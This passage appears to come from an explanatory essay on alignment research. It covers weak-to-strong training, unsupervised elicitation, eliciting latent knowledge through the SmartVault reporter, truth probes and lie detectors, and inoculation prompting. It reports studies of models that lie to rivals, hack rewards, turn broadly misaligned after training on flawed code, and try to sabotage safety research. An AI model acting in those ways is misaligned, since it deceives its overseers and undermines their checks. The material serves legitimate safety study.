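Researchers need the correct labels to train the supervisor and the ceiling, and to score all three models. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they also compared their students with the correct labels many times while improving their methods, which can make a method look better than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good variations, and chance typically moves each measured PGR by about 5 points. The best of the 20 will usually appear about 9 points better than the average.

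The researchers set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while they developed the methods, so the large gains on that model and those tasks are unlikely to be due to selection alone. But the tasks they set aside were still two-answer questions with a balanced answer key, so the results don't show how the methods would do on other kinds of work.

The test questions also came from the same datasets as the training questions, so they could not reveal a rule that fails only on new kinds of cases. Suppose a careless trainee labels the first depot's 100 parcels and gets 90 right, and a student trained on those labels learns the sticker rule. Suppose also that on further parcels from either depot, the trainee gets 90% right and the ceiling gets 100%. At the first depot, the student gets 100%, so the PGR is 100%. At the second depot, if the company wanted to protect glass, the student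 gets 60%, so the PGR is (60 − 90)/(100 − 90) = −300%.

Later methods use correct labels more sparingly. Lang and colleagues train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly, which requires correct labels from other datasets. If it probably can, they train it on its own answer, and otherwise on an adjusted weak label. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, this raised the PGR from 46% to 65% on a set of science questions and from 4% to 15% on BoolQ.

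*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to filter the weak labels. A small network, trained on a limited set of correct labels, uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict when the supervisor is right. The student trains only on the labels that pass this filter. On general knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles, students trained this way did nearly as well as students trained on correct labels, and sometimes better. This may be good enough for tasks where people can check a small sample, but the sample has to include cases like the disputed parcels at the second depot.

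### Proving a gain without knowing the target

In one theoretical result, a researcher can calculate the student's improvement without any correct labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks where the answer is a number. They write d(f, g) for the average squared difference between two functions and prove that

d(student, target) ≤ d(supervisor, target) − d(student, supervisor).

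The last term is the misfit, the student's remaining disagreement with the labels it trained on. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least this amount. The theorem assumes that the student finds the best fit to the weak labels within a set of functions that contains the target and is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it.

For example, suppose a student always gives two similar parcels the same fragility score, and the trainee has scored them 2 and 6. The student's best fit is 4 for both, so the misfit is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4.

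| Scores the company wants | Trainee's error | Student's error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 and 0 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 and 6 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

In the first two rows, the improvement equals the misfit, whichever scores the company wants. A researcher can therefore know that the student improved by 4 without knowing what it was supposed to learn. But the PGR calculated from these errors depends on the target, and is 80% in the first row and 20% in the second, although the labels and the student are identical. In the third row, the trainee was right to treat the parcels differently. No function available to the student matches that target, so the theorem does not apply, and all of the student's disagreement with the trainee is error.

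*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification, and Xu and colleagues derived a related result that does not require a convex set. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proved that the student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. A student therefore has to disagree with its supervisor to improve much on it, but ordinary training reduces disagreement. Disagreement also allows the student to become worse than its supervisor.

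In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) show that in a simple type of network, under favourable conditions, the student's error can shrink in proportion to the square of the teacher's. If the teacher's error falls to a tenth of its former value, the student's falls to about a hundredth. For other targets and stopping times, they find smaller gains or none. All these results compare the student with a target the mathematician has specified, so they describe when a student will get closer to a given intent but don't establish what that intent is.

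### Three checks that need no answer key

Burns and colleagues suggest three properties of the desired generalization that researchers may be able to measure without correct labels. The student should disagree with the weak labels when they are wrong. The concept it learns should be salient, or natural, to the model, so that fine-tuning does not have to change the model much. Its answers should be consistent, both logically and across different wordings of the same question.

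Suppose the company applies these checks to two students trained on the careless trainee's labels, one that sorts by glass and one that sorts by sticker. Both disagree with the same 10 labels from the first depot. The company can count those disagreements, but it cannot tell whether they are justified without knowing which labels are wrong. Both students are also consistent, since each always gives opposite answers to "Is this parcel for the gentle belt?" and "Is this parcel for the ordinary belt?" The salience check may even favour stickers, because they are easier to detect.

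Salience is also hard to measure without an answer key. Burns and colleagues tested how well a linear classifier could read the correct answers from a model's internal activity, but they had to train the classifier on correct labels. Its accuracy rose from 72% to 78% after they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, which suggests that the fine-tuning had made the task more salient.

The checks can still rule out some bad students. A perfect copy of the trainee fails the first, and a student that answers erratically fails the third. Burns and colleagues present the checks as properties a good student should have, not as a full definition, and call for researchers to find more. A student that has learned a salient and consistent concept other than the intended one can pass all three.

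### Training without a supervisor

Some researchers have removed the weak supervisor altogether and use properties like these to produce the labels. This is called unsupervised elicitation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels D with a high score

U(D) = α Σ log P(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions in D).

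The sum measures how well the model can predict each label y<sub>i</sub> for its input x<sub>i</sub> from all the other labelled examples, and α sets the sum's weight in the score. Labels contradict each other if, for example, they mark two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or revises labels one at a time, repairs contradictions, and keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally ones that lower it. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

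Models trained this way judged solutions to school mathematics problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. On a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. The third task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two answers, and the correct label was the majority vote of four people. ICM agreed with the majority on 68.0% of examples, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on labels from one person per example.

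Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet using preferences that the model had labelled itself. When scored by another of Anthropic's reward models, it did about as well on average as an assistant trained with human labels. The researchers still specified what they wanted in words, by asking which output was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". They note that people would have to check whether a model interprets such a description as intended.

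One test of ICM's limits used an imaginary person who loves poems about the sun. In each pair of poems, the preferred one contained the word "sun", but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's existing standard for a good poem didn't match this person's taste, and nothing in the task revealed it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for both the method's successes and this failure. It proves that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model's expectations approximate the process that generated the data well, which means the model must already expect roughly what its designers want.

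In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found a simpler explanation for much of ICM's success. Showing a model a few examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so the examples probably help by clarifying the task and its format. Increasing the number of training examples from 2,000 to about 30,000 raised accuracy by about another 10 percentage points with correct labels, but the label-free methods they tried improved less, and in most cases not at all.

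They also found that correct answers had leaked into one of ICM's tests. In the test of misconceptions, the rule for contradictions came from the answer key, and it forced all the false answers to a question to share a label. If the model recognized one of them as false, it got the rest right automatically. When they tried to reproduce ICM on the helpfulness task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a developer without correct labels would not have known when to stop.

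### When another concept is more salient

These successes came on tasks where the correct answer was also the most salient concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests where another concept was more salient. They tried several label-free methods, including contrast-consistent search, which looks inside a network for a feature that separates contradictory statements. They also tried easy-to-hard methods, which use correct labels from an easier task.

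One test used public statements that differed in both truth and political leaning. Every method mostly identified political leaning when the prompt was about that, but when the prompt was about truth, all but one type of method still produced labels that matched political leaning better than truth. Another test added a character who randomly agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the accuracy of most methods dropped by more than 10 percentage points.

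Labels that follow political leaning can be as orderly as labels that follow truth, like those of the student that sorts parcels by sticker. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, where a supervisor's labels might help rule out political leaning. Those labels would help less if the supervisor's mistakes also followed political leaning. The researchers also tried combining several label-free predictors and adding correct labels from easy tasks. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably.

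They knew about these failures because they had the correct answers. A company using such a method to detect lawbreaking too subtle for people to notice would have no correct answers to check its results against. Canavan and colleagues warn that the method could then fail unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

### Questions without a correct answer

A better labeller may also have no definite answer, as the manager had none for the violin. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with claims about what governments ought to do. They wanted a model to give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones and intermediate scores to the political claims. Some methods judged the mathematics well, but all the label-free and easy-to-hard methods were about as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics. Somebody who did not know that the political questions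 had no agreed answer could mistake those scores for knowledge of the right policy.

Alignment research itself includes tasks whose results people find hard to judge, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls "fuzzy". Developers could train an AI agent for such research on a related task that they can judge, but this helps only if performance on the two tasks stays closely correlated, including after deployment. Somebody therefore has to check whether the agent's good performance has carried over to the real task. According to the paper, it is unclear whether splitting the research into simpler questions, or having AI systems debate the result, would work for this.

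## Intent as a concept inside the model

A representational definition may help where nobody knows the right answers, because it lets researchers judge a model by the internal concept that produces its answers. Researchers have mostly looked for the concept of truth. If a model's answers reliably reflected the information it had about the results of its actions, people could judge those results for themselves.

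### Intended and instrumental policies

Suppose developers train an AI to make money and to answer questions about the world, but can train its answers only on questions that people can answer reliably. In 2021, Paul Christiano distinguished two policies that the AI might learn. Under the intended policy, it answers as well as it can from what it knows. If it bought shares because it expects a merger, it mentions the merger when somebody asks. Under the instrumental policy, it gives whatever answer scores well in training, for instance by predicting what a person would answer. The two policies give the same answers to the training questions but differ on questions that people would get wrong.

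An AI with the instrumental policy behaves well only while doing so serves its aims, like the paperclip system that works for wages. It isn't necessarily scheming, though, since its only aim might be to score well.

It is hard to guess which policy training would produce. The intended policy may be simple, because the AI only has to put what it already knows into words. But it would have to learn to do that from scratch, whereas an AI that makes money probably has to predict people anyway and could reuse that ability for the instrumental policy. Christiano's impression was that many optimists in machine learning were counting on training to produce the intended policy, while many alignment researchers were sceptical of the whole approach.

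### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned the problem into a thought experiment. An AI guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, which has a camera and many devices for stopping robbers. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera would show if the AI followed a given plan. The AI then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people.

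A plan too complicated for people to follow might let a robber take the diamond while a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of it. The predicted video would look perfect. But to predict it correctly, the predictor must have accounted for the screen, so in some sense it contains information about the theft.

The developers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on scenarios simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly about complicated ones.

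Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a clear failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong. The best evidence that the model knows this is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

### Two Bayes nets

To show how the reporter could go wrong, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The human's net might contain the variable "where the diamond is", with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have one variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is there.

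One possible reporter, the direct translator, works out each of the human's variables from the predictor's variables. It searches the points in space for the diamond and checks whether that location counts as "in the vault". The other, the human simulator, takes only the plan and the video from the predictor's net and applies the human's own reasoning to them. It therefore gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video.

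| Scenario | In the room | On camera | Human's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | No diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Misleading reflection | Diamond | Pedestal looks empty | No | Yes | No |
| Theft behind a screen | No diamond | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only scenarios like the first two, both reporters' answers match every label, so training on those labels doesn't favor either reporter. The two would answer differently about the theft behind a screen, but nobody can label that scenario correctly from the video.

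Labelling errors make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 scenarios and a reflection misleads them in 20. The direct translator reports honestly, so it disagrees with those 20 labels, while the human simulator reproduces all 1,000. Training then favours the simulator because it fits the data better. As in weak-to-strong training, this happens only if the errors follow a pattern.

Friedl and colleagues prove formal versions of both results. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. If an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally in all situations ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, by their theorem about ambiguous training environments. This leaves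 open whether developers could prevent this by also examining how an agent computes its answers.

### Telling the reporters apart by their structure

Christiano and colleagues looked for a structural feature of the human simulator that developers could penalize, such as complexity. The simulator has to contain the human's entire model of the world, whereas the translator only needs a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor. But the human's model has a fixed size, while the predictor can keep growing. If the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms or fields, the rule for "how many people are in the room" could become longer than a complete description of how a person reasons.

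Timing might also distinguish an honest reporter from a simulator. The predictor computes that the robber has taken the diamond before it computes what the camera will show an hour later. An honest reporter could answer at the first point, while a simulator would often need the predicted video. Developers could therefore penalize reporters that rely on late stages of the computation. This fails if the robber undetectably disables the camera before deciding whether to steal, because what people will believe is then settled before what actually happens.

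In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas, and according to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32. One proposal described a series of thefts in which the robber puts up the screen faster each time. Once the robber is fast enough to put it up between two frames of the video, the simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", but the translator's answers hardly change. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, in which adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then have to jump too.

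The Alignment Research Center rejects a method if it can think of any case in which the method fails. Its counterexamples therefore show that these penalties are not guaranteed to work, but not that they would usually fail on the networks people train.

### Concepts with no counterpart

The direct translator exists only if the human's concepts correspond to something in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues expect each variable in the human's net to be some function of the predictor's variables. This expectation seems safe for the location of a diamond.

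*The Pointers Problem*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, explains why the assumption can fail. People care about things they can only infer, such as whether a stranger is happy. They also care about the thing itself, not just their estimate of it. A person may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, even though they will never find out. What people value is therefore a function of variables in their own model of the world. The pointers problem is to specify what those variables correspond to in the world, or in another model of it, and what "correspond" means.

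An AI with a very different model of the world from ours would probably still notice the pattern that trees share, because examining one tree helps it predict others. By contrast, someone may sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but an accurate model of the world contains nothing that the wish could refer to.

Suppose the owner of the SmartVault asks whether the ghost in the vault is content. The translator has no function to apply, but the human simulator can still answer by predicting what the owner would conclude from the video. It does not make sense to say that the simulator's answer is wrong and that an honest reporter would have given the right one. People who stop believing in ghosts usually revise what they care about. An AI could try to follow the revision they would endorse, but that standard is counterfactual again because it relies on an idealized version of the person.

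Intermediate cases are probably more common. The manager at the delivery company may want "fragile" parcels on the gentle belt, while the sorting system estimates how much force each parcel can withstand from each side. Wine glasses packed upright might survive a drop onto the base but not onto a side. Many functions of those estimates would match the manager's judgments about every parcel she has seen but differ from her judgments about new ones.

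Christiano and colleagues consider only plain questions about concrete things, and Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers share the same variables. Both choices make the problem easier to state, but they also mean that a solution would cover concepts like diamonds first, then fragility, and only later honesty or fairness.

### Searching for truth by its consistency

Researchers need a way to find the right concept in a network, even for plain questions. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's activations (the numbers the network computes while processing a text). This normally requires correct labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

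Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe gives each statement a probability of being true, p<sup>+</sup> for "Yes" and p<sup>−</sup> for "No". Before training, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. They then adjust the probe to minimize the average over all questions of

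[p<sup>+</sup> − (1 − p<sup>−</sup>)]<sup>2</sup> + min{p<sup>+</sup>, p<sup>−</sup>}<sup>2</sup>.

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe for setting both near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across five language models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment to balance their answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. CCS also stayed accurate when the researchers tried to mislead a model by first showing it questions with wrong answers. The accuracy of that model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

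The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true". If every probability p becomes 1 − p, the first term stays the same, and so does the second when the two probabilities add up to 1. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one. They also describe how statements joined by "and" could in principle identify the right reading without labels. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same symmetry in behaviour, which fits a person's wants and the exact opposite of those wants equally well.

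### Other features that fit

CCS assumes that few features of a network other than truth behave this consistently. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can do so. If a feature h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, a probe with p<sup>+</sup> = h and p<sup>−</sup> = 1 − h has zero loss. For the question "Should this parcel go on the gentle belt?", h could be the presence of glass, the presence of a sticker, or whether the parcel number is even.

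The proof shows that such probes are possible, but a network's activations might still make truth the easiest feature to find. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what happens when another feature stands out. They asked a language model whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

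Nobody would leave such words in real data, so another test added a character's opinion, "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt showed that Alice misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but did not give her opinion of the text being classified. Almost half the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers about companies. They differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

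More consistency rules might exclude the banana feature. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that they would exclude Alice's beliefs, because anyone's coherent beliefs obey the rules of logic, and representing the beliefs of many kinds of people would help a model predict text from the internet. A human simulator would also be consistent. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may not have found Alice's beliefs. A probe could get the same results by checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the answer at the end of the prompt.

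### Quirky models

Experiments on this problem need a model whose output is false in a known way while the truth is still available inside it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models by fine-tuning each of eight language models separately on 12 sets of questions. These quirky models answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appears. In the addition task, for instance, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 12 + 25 = 37 and accepts 12 + 25 = 47.

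The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true case than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, a perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that scores every false case above every true one gets 0. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts.

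A harder test resembles the SmartVault. Probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and had to give the right answers to Bob's hardest. Probes trained to give Bob's answers scored an AUROC of 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best type of probe averaged 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between these scores. CCS recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including the hard ones, which removes much of the advantage of needing no labels.

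These results are encouraging, but they depended on which layer of the network the researchers probed. Probes on middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer when Bob's name appeared, while those on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues point out that their training data allow both outcomes, because the correct answer and what the model will say are always the same in prompts with Alice. A probe trained on those prompts could be tracking either. They therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer, a rule they based on how probes had performed in these experiments.

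### What a probe measures

A probe's training data can be ambiguous in the same way as the parcel labels, which fit both the glass rule and the sticker rule. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls this ambiguity perfect aliasing and shows that it can badly mislead a researcher. In the experiment, a language model receives a secret number, 0 or 1, in its prompt. It earns a reward for telling an ally the truth and for telling a rival the opposite. After training, the model lied to rivals in every test.

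A probe trained to detect the secret number in conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. The true number is also the answer the model is supposed to give to allies, but the true and prescribed answers are opposites with rivals, so a score of 0.006 for detecting the truth is equivalent to 0.994 for detecting the prescribed answer. The low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it, because a second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

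Checking the probe on more conversations with allies would not reveal this. In another of Jayabahu's tests, two probes were perfectly accurate with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The remedy is to include cases where the two labels differ, so researchers must know the truth in some conversations where the model lies. That is easy in a game with a secret number but may be impossible for a theft hidden behind a screen. Jayabahu also notes that the prompt states the number, so the successful probe may only be detecting a stored copy of it. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the model uses it. A representational definition also requires the concept to produce the model's answers. In the quirky models, a probe can find the truth even when Bob's rule determines what the model says.

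Other work suggests that truth probes transfer to only some new situations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for five types of true statement worked well on one another's statements in Llama-3.3-70B, but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on every type together did well on all of them. A general direction for truth may therefore exist even when training on one type does not find it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that a truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds, which could matter for plausible falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed.

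To grade a probe, researchers also have to decide what the model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what it consistently says when it is acting as a helpful assistant and has no reason to lie. The researchers asked each question five times and dropped the questions the assistant got wrong. This method is reasonable for testing whether a probe still works during role-play, but it uses the model's behaviour to grade a probe of its internals. It also excludes the cases that matter most for the SmartVault, where the model knows something nobody else can check.

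*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) cites a study showing that existing models fine-tuned to lie often do not believe what they deny. The study's researchers built new ones after verifying the belief. On these, activation-based detectors did much worse, but a judge that read the model's written reasoning still did well. In the quirky models, at least, probes trained on correct labels could recover the correct information almost as well from prompts with Bob as from prompts with Alice.

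Asking a model may sometimes be enough to learn what it believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from a large number of their responses and used them to predict other responses. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the same predictive performance, but weaker models were much worse at summarizing their beliefs. With the SmartVault, however, the question is whether to trust the reporter's answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to make such answers more trustworthy by telling a model during training how good the oversight is, across a range of levels, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This requires the model to generalize from the imperfect evaluators it saw in training.

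### Removing a concept during training

Developers who can find a concept in a network can also stop the network from using it. Casademunt and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe how it works. The developers identify a set of directions in the network's activations that represents an unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, they remove those directions from the activations, both when the network computes an answer and when the training program works out how to adjust it. With a single direction v of length 1, the activations h become

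h − (h·v)v.

Suppose the sorting system represents each parcel by two numbers, one for glass and one for a sticker. At the first depot, the gentle parcels are (1, 1) and the ordinary ones are (0, 0). If the company removes the sticker direction, (0, 1), the gentle parcels become (1, 0). Glass is then the only difference, so the system has to learn the glass rule, and the company needs no labels from the second depot.

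In a real network, the directions may overlap. If the directions for glass and stickers had a cosine of 0.6, removing the sticker direction would also shorten the glass direction to 0.8 of its length. Concepts that the developers have not noticed are a harder problem, because the system can still learn from them.

Riché and colleagues compared a modified version of CAFT with several other methods in nine experiments. In each experiment, the training data showed a desired and an undesired trait together, and the goal was to teach the model only the desired one. On average, some of the other methods better balanced keeping the desired trait with suppressing the undesired one. Results varied a lot between experiments and the confidence intervals were wide, so this is weak evidence against the original CAFT.

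The researchers decided which traits were undesired. Few people would dispute some of their choices, such as hate speech, but the list also includes a poetic style, which many users would like. In another experiment, they trained a model on French text written in a cipher, treating French as desired and the cipher as undesired. A company that wanted an assistant to write in that cipher could have used the same text and made the opposite choice.

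The delivery company has to make this choice too. If it sells gentle handling as a service, it should remove the direction for glass and keep the one for stickers. CAFT lets the company act on its purpose without labelling more parcels, but somebody has to know that purpose before choosing which direction to remove. Removing the sticker direction would also not settle where the violin should go, because whether the system treats a violin like glass would still depend on how the network happens to represent the two.

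## Changing the stated purpose while keeping the rewards fixed

Developers can influence what a model learns by changing only the instructions that accompany its training examples, which, unlike removing a concept from the network, does not require access to its activations. To test how much the training signal determines by itself, researchers have trained two copies of a model on the same answers, given each copy a different account of what the answers are for, and compared how the copies behave afterwards.

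*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment of this kind. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws nobody had asked for. The models then misbehaved on unrelated topics, such as by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to many others emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues also trained other models on the same flawed code, but changed the requests to ask for it explicitly, for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class on secure programming. These models did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests.

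The answers were identical, so they alone cannot explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggested that a teacher's request explains the flaws without implying that the assistant is malicious.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting applies this idea deliberately. When training data show an unwanted behaviour, developers add an instruction requesting or permitting that behaviour to the training prompts, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method at about the same time, in papers that share the title *Inoculation Prompting*.

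In the simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. They then gave it general questions without any special instruction:

| Instruction during training | Answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | Spanish, in capitals |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | English, often in capitals |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | Spanish, almost never in capitals |

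One sentence determined which of two traits the model learned from the same answers. The method also reduced emergent misalignment. When Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example of flawed code, the models gave far fewer misaligned answers on other topics, although they still wrote flawed code without the instruction. A similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors did not have this effect.

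Wichers and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programs that pass one visible test by hard-coding its answer. They counted a new program as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests. Training with an instruction to write code that works only on the visible test made the model cheat less and solve more problems than training without it. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than before training, even though every training example was a hack. They think it still learned to write valid code and follow instructions. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use C#, worked much worse.

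Another of their experiments resembles the parcel case. A model learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. The test data reversed this pattern. A model trained without an instruction relied on ambiance and did badly. Telling a model in its training prompt that reviews in the ambiance category score higher recovered most of the lost accuracy, but telling it the same about shoe size did not.

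### Why the request may work

Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model. Wichers and colleagues put a similar idea into a formula. The level of a trait after training, tested without the instruction, is roughly

T<sub>after</sub> = T<sub>0</sub> + k(T\* − T<sub>s</sub>).

T<sub>0</sub> is the trait's level in the untrained model, T<sub>s</sub> is its level in the same model with the instruction, and T\* is the level that the training data reward. The factor k is the share of the change that remains after the instruction is removed.

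Suppose a model cheats on 5% of tasks before training, the training answers always cheat, and k is 1. If training uses no instruction, T<sub>s</sub> equals T<sub>0</sub>, so cheating rises to 5 + (100 − 5) = 100%. If training uses an instruction that makes the untrained model cheat on 90% of tasks, training adds only 10 points, and the trained model cheats on 15% of tasks without the instruction.

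The same formula applies to traits developers want. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief, with an instruction to be brief. The model learned almost all the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. However, when the answers were empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful also stopped the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

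This would be a problem for the delivery company if it wanted a language model to learn the glass rule. If the model were told to send stickered parcels to the gentle belt, it could sort all 100 training parcels correctly by following that instruction, so training would not push it to learn about glass. In the restaurant experiment, the model still had to read each review to choose between a 3 and a 4.

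The evidence for the formula is mixed. In four cases, instructions that made the untrained model misbehave more also tended to work better in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But the instructions also worked on Qwen 2, even though none of them made the untrained model cheat and the formula implies that such instructions should have no effect.

It is also unclear whether models respond to the stated purpose or only to the request. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", for example, does not explain why anyone would want flawed code. In the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project wrote that the original theory was about matching the instructions to the rewarded behaviour, so that a model that hacks is still obeying. The same person now thinks the instructions work by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training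 does not strengthen a "reward hacking persona". The experiments in *Inoculation Adapters* are also evidence for this view. The researchers replaced the instruction with an adapter, a removable set of extra weights that produces the unwanted trait but does not describe the training situation. The adapter seems to have worked better than an instruction in many cases.

### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training

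The most realistic test comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models information about reward hacks, then trained them by reinforcement learning on tasks they could hack. According to a summary in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the models reliably learned to hack and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research.

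Dubiński and colleagues report that changing the instructions to tell the models that hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced the broader misalignment by 75–90%. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Anthropic has since begun using inoculation prompting to train Claude.

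This experiment kept the reward rule fixed, but the rewarded examples could still change, because in reinforcement learning a model produces its own answers and a different instruction can lead to different ones. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried a version closer to the supervised experiments. They took finished attempts, rewrote the prompts to say that hacking was okay, and fine-tuned a model on them. The model was still misaligned, especially in agent tasks.

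The wording of the instructions may explain part of the difference. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general instructions worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, whereas Wichers and colleagues had to describe the specific hack to get the best results from supervised training. A developer can describe the hack only after learning how the model will cheat.

### Correct answers that teach cheating

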